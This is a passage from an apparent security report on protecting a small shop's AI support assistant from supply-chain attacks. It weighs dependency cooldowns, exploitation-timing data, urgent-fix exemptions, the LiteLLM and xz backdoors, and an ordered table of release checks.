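GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the figure for chalk and debug, *Dependency cooldowns* gives the one for Nx, and *CHASE* (2026) gives the last. That last package was downloaded 37,100 times between March 2021 and November 2024, when someone noticed it was malicious.

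*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes William Woodruff's study of ten prominent attacks. Woodruff, who popularised the idea of waiting to install updates, found that eight of the ten lasted less than a week, and he estimates that waiting reduces exposure by 80% to 90%.

This estimate applies to famous attacks, many of which became famous because they hit popular packages and people noticed. The sample cannot include undetected malware. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) goes further and accepts only one of Woodruff's claims, that waiting is easy. But there is good evidence that attacks are short-lived when they take over a popular package, which is the main danger to the shop's gateway. All five of the quick cases in the table would have ended within a one-day wait.

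### How soon attackers exploit new flaws

VulnCheck, a security company, found evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day the CVE record appeared. The median time from the record to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* gives a mean of minus seven days, so on average, attacks began a week before the fix existed. Both figures can be right, because a few flaws that attackers used long before disclosure can pull the mean below zero while the median stays high, and because the two companies collected different cases.

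Most flaws never appear in such statistics. For every 1,000 CVE records published in that half-year, VulnCheck added about 14 flaws to its list of exploited ones. The shop could therefore delay most fixes by a week at little risk. But a few fixes are urgent, including some for software like the shop's. VulnCheck's list included 28 flaws in AI products. In attacks on one of these products, Langflow, intruders collected passwords and keys, probably including keys for commercial models.

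A one-week wait is short compared with the delays many teams already have. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases with security fixes. The median was 110.6 days in projects with no sign of Dependabot and 10.4 days in those that had set it up to propose regular updates. Some of this difference may exist because more careful teams use Dependabot. But for a team that would otherwise update in ten days, another seven is a large increase. *YUL* (2026) also objects that waiting periods lengthen the time a project spends on versions with known flaws.

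### Exceptions for urgent fixes

The usual answer is to exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot proposes them immediately and turns off the wait in some package managers so they can be installed. Hex, the Elixir package manager, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has an advisory. In pip and uv, a developer can set the wait to zero for a single command.

An attacker could try to use the exemption by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. One reader of Brockmeier's article argued that anybody can get a CVE identifier, while another replied that an identifier attracts attention, which somebody hiding malware would rather avoid.

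The shop can make this kind of abuse harder by skipping the wait only if an advisory names the version it has installed. It would then install the exact version that the advisory recommends, even if a newer one exists. In April, that version would have been LiteLLM 1.83.7. The shop would still run the package scan and every other check.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends patching within as little as three days when, for example, attackers are already exploiting a flaw or the vulnerable system is open to the internet. A seven-day wait without exceptions would miss that deadline. With an exception for such cases, the shop would have had about a day and a half to install the LiteLLM fix before the first known attack. If the fix broke something, the shop could have closed the gateway to outside callers while looking for the cause.

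### A seven-day wait against LiteLLM and xz

Suppose the shop installs a release w days after it is published, and someone exposes the release as malicious L days after publication. The shop avoids the release if L is less than w, and otherwise runs it for L − w days.

For LiteLLM in March, L was about 0.1 days, so any wait of a few hours or more would have been enough. The backdoored releases of xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, were public for about five weeks in 2024. A shop that installed one after seven days would have run it for

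35 − 7 = 28 days

The shop would have had to wait more than five weeks to avoid the xz backdoor, and to accept the same delay for every ordinary improvement. Tanaka and colleagues note that the attacker had spent a long time winning the trust of xz's maintainer. An attacker that patient could probably keep malware inactive for another few weeks if waiting became common.

A waiting period set in pip would not have covered xz anyway, because the shop gets such libraries from its container's operating system. Linux distributions have their own delays. According to Nesbitt, new packages usually spend 2 to 10 days in Debian's unstable version before moving to its testing version, and the stable version gets updates through a separate process. Building the container on Debian's stable version would therefore protect the shop better from a new malicious library than most waiting periods do.

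GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against backdoors planted to stay inactive. It also says waiting works poorly against compromised build systems, which seems too pessimistic, because how well waiting works depends on how quickly somebody finds the malware, however it got in. Attackers took control of LiteLLM's build pipeline in October and published through TanStack's in May, and both sets of malicious releases were removed within a day.

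### If everybody waits

Paterson objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, who get hurt so that the rest are warned. Brockmeier reports another objection, that waiting might stop working if everybody did it, because malware could then go unnoticed until the wait was over. McMahon's discovery of the LiteLLM malware lends some support to both objections, because he found it when his laptop froze after he had installed it.

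Woodruff replies that security companies do most of the searching for malware, and they earn money by finding it early. They examine releases soon after publication, whether or not anyone else has installed them. The telnyx case fits this account, since reports from trusted researchers triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine. The TanStack attack also fits, since an outside researcher noticed it in under half an hour. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* describes a scanner that found 219 malicious packages on PyPI, all of which PyPI's staff confirmed and removed.

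The LiteLLM attack supports these objections less than it seems to, because a sandbox that installed version 1.82.8 and started Python would probably have frozen just as McMahon's laptop did. Still, no scanner is known to have raised the alarm before he did, and nobody knows how long one would have taken. The telnyx attack came three days later, when researchers already knew what that group's malware looked like.

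If everybody waited, the shop would probably lose some protection from malware that scanners miss and victims notice, but keep most of it. It is also unlikely that everybody would wait, because some people will always want the newest version.

Paterson would prefer PyPI to hold each new release for a few days before publishing it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and PyPI could notify the maintainers that it was coming. The notice would have been particularly effective in March, because LiteLLM's maintainers had not made the releases that appeared under their name. Users would not have to configure anything, and an attack could be discovered without harming early users first.

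Woodruff agrees that such a queue would be better but thinks publishers would be hard to persuade because they are used to instant distribution. The registry would also need a fast route for urgent fixes, which could be abused like any other exemption. *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes a different compromise, in which new releases would reach users in stages. Until a registry adopts one of these ideas, the shop has to delay updates itself.

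### A release sequence for the support assistant

The table lists the checks in the order the shop could run them. The first column gives each check and its input. The set-up times for the model checks, the component list and the deployment check are rough estimates.

| Check and input | Decision | If the check is unavailable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Mirror:** a requested release and its upload date | Admit it after seven days, or sooner if it fixes a flaw in the installed version | Build from files already in the mirror | A subscription or a server to maintain, and a week's delay |
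| **2. Pin:** the lockfile and the downloaded files | Refuse any file whose hash is not in the lockfile | Stop the build | A day or two to set up |
| **3. SCA:** the lockfile and current advisories | Block serious flaws that have a fix, unless somebody has recorded an exception | Use yesterday's advisories for one day, then stop | About a week to set up, then time to review alerts |
| **4. Package scan:** new or changed packages, before installation | Hold suspicious packages for a person to review | Keep the old version | About half a minute of computing per package, plus false alarms |
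| **5. Model-format check:** the files of a model or adapter | Accept safetensors, and refuse pickle files, custom code and unexplained template changes | Do not load the model | Half a day to set up, then minutes per model |
| **6. Signature and identity check:** files, signatures or attestations, and a list of expected signers and sources | Refuse a wrong signer or source, or a missing signature where the supplier has agreed to sign | Keep the old version | A day to set up, and about a minute to hash a 140 GB model |
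| **7. Behavioural test:** the complete assistant, with a test refund system | Block unauthorised refunds, and have a person review other changed answers | Do not release a new model, adapter or template | Several days to write the tests, then an hour or two per change |
| **8. Signed component list:** the hashes of everything approved | Sign only if every earlier check has passed | Do not publish | Half a day to set up, and a signing account to protect |
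| **9. Check at deployment:** the container, the model and the signed list | Start only if the hashes match | Leave running servers alone and start no new ones | About a minute each time a server loads a 140 GB model |

The figures for pinning and SCA follow the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies*, which puts hash pinning in the first day or two of work and advisory scanning in a second phase of about a week. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* took an average of 34 seconds per package, so 40 updates a month would take about 23 minutes of computing. Reviewing the results can also be quick, as the multinational company in *One Detector Fits All* needed only a few minutes a day to check its false alarms.

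The package scan comes before installation because installation can run code. The signature check has to come before a model is converted to another format because conversion changes the hashes. The behavioural test runs the new components, so it comes after the checks for malicious code, and it should still use an isolated machine without real credentials. The component list comes late because it has to describe the exact files that passed.

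An unavailable check should not count as a pass. In most cases the shop loses little by stopping, because the old version of the assistant is still running. Two situations are harder. If a scanner is down while attackers are exploiting a flaw in the gateway, a second person could approve the fix after comparing the package with its source code, and the shop could run the missing scan later. If the deployment check fails when many customers arrive at once, the shop cannot add servers, so it could keep one or two spare servers running with components that have already passed.

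For an urgent fix to one package, the shop can skip the wait and the model checks, as long as the model's files have not changed. The remaining steps, including the assistant's ordinary tests, would take an afternoon at most, well under the time attackers took to exploit LiteLLM in April.

### What a team of three should do first

A team of three should begin with a lockfile that contains hashes, and use it for the assistant, the developers' tools and the build pipeline. Setting this up takes a day or two, and most of the later checks depend on it because they require an exact record of the files the shop will install.

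The next step is a seven-day wait before installing new releases, set on every laptop and in the pipeline. Setting it up takes minutes, and nobody has to judge whether a package is malicious. Together with the lockfile, it would have kept out both LiteLLM compromises, the malicious TanStack packages and the malicious Guardrails AI release. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* recommends a week and treats one day as the minimum. Three days would also have been enough in these cases, but a week allows for weekends and holidays, and the exception for urgent fixes removes most of the disadvantage of waiting longer.

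The team has to start SCA at the same time as the waiting period. Without SCA, it would not know which fixes to exempt from the wait, and the shop could have spent a week running a gateway that strangers were attacking. The team can begin with automatic alerts and postpone detailed severity rules until it has seen how many alerts arrive.

The same week, the team can refuse pickle files and turn off `trust_remote_code`. It should also remove publishing and cloud credentials from any build step that doesn't need them, which limits the damage if malware gets past the other defences.

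A package scan of the gateway and the filtering library is a sensible next project, since those two packages handle the most sensitive data. The team can put off the mirror until it has more machines than it can reliably configure by hand. Signature checks are worth adding as soon as the contractor agrees to sign, but the shop would gain little from requiring signatures on every model while so few publishers sign theirs. Behavioural tests take the most work and are needed mainly when the model, adapter or template changes, so the team could write them before its next model upgrade.

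The three also need to agree on who reads security alerts at weekends, because if an advisory appears at 6 p.m. on a Friday, 36 hours later it is still 6 a.m. on Sunday.
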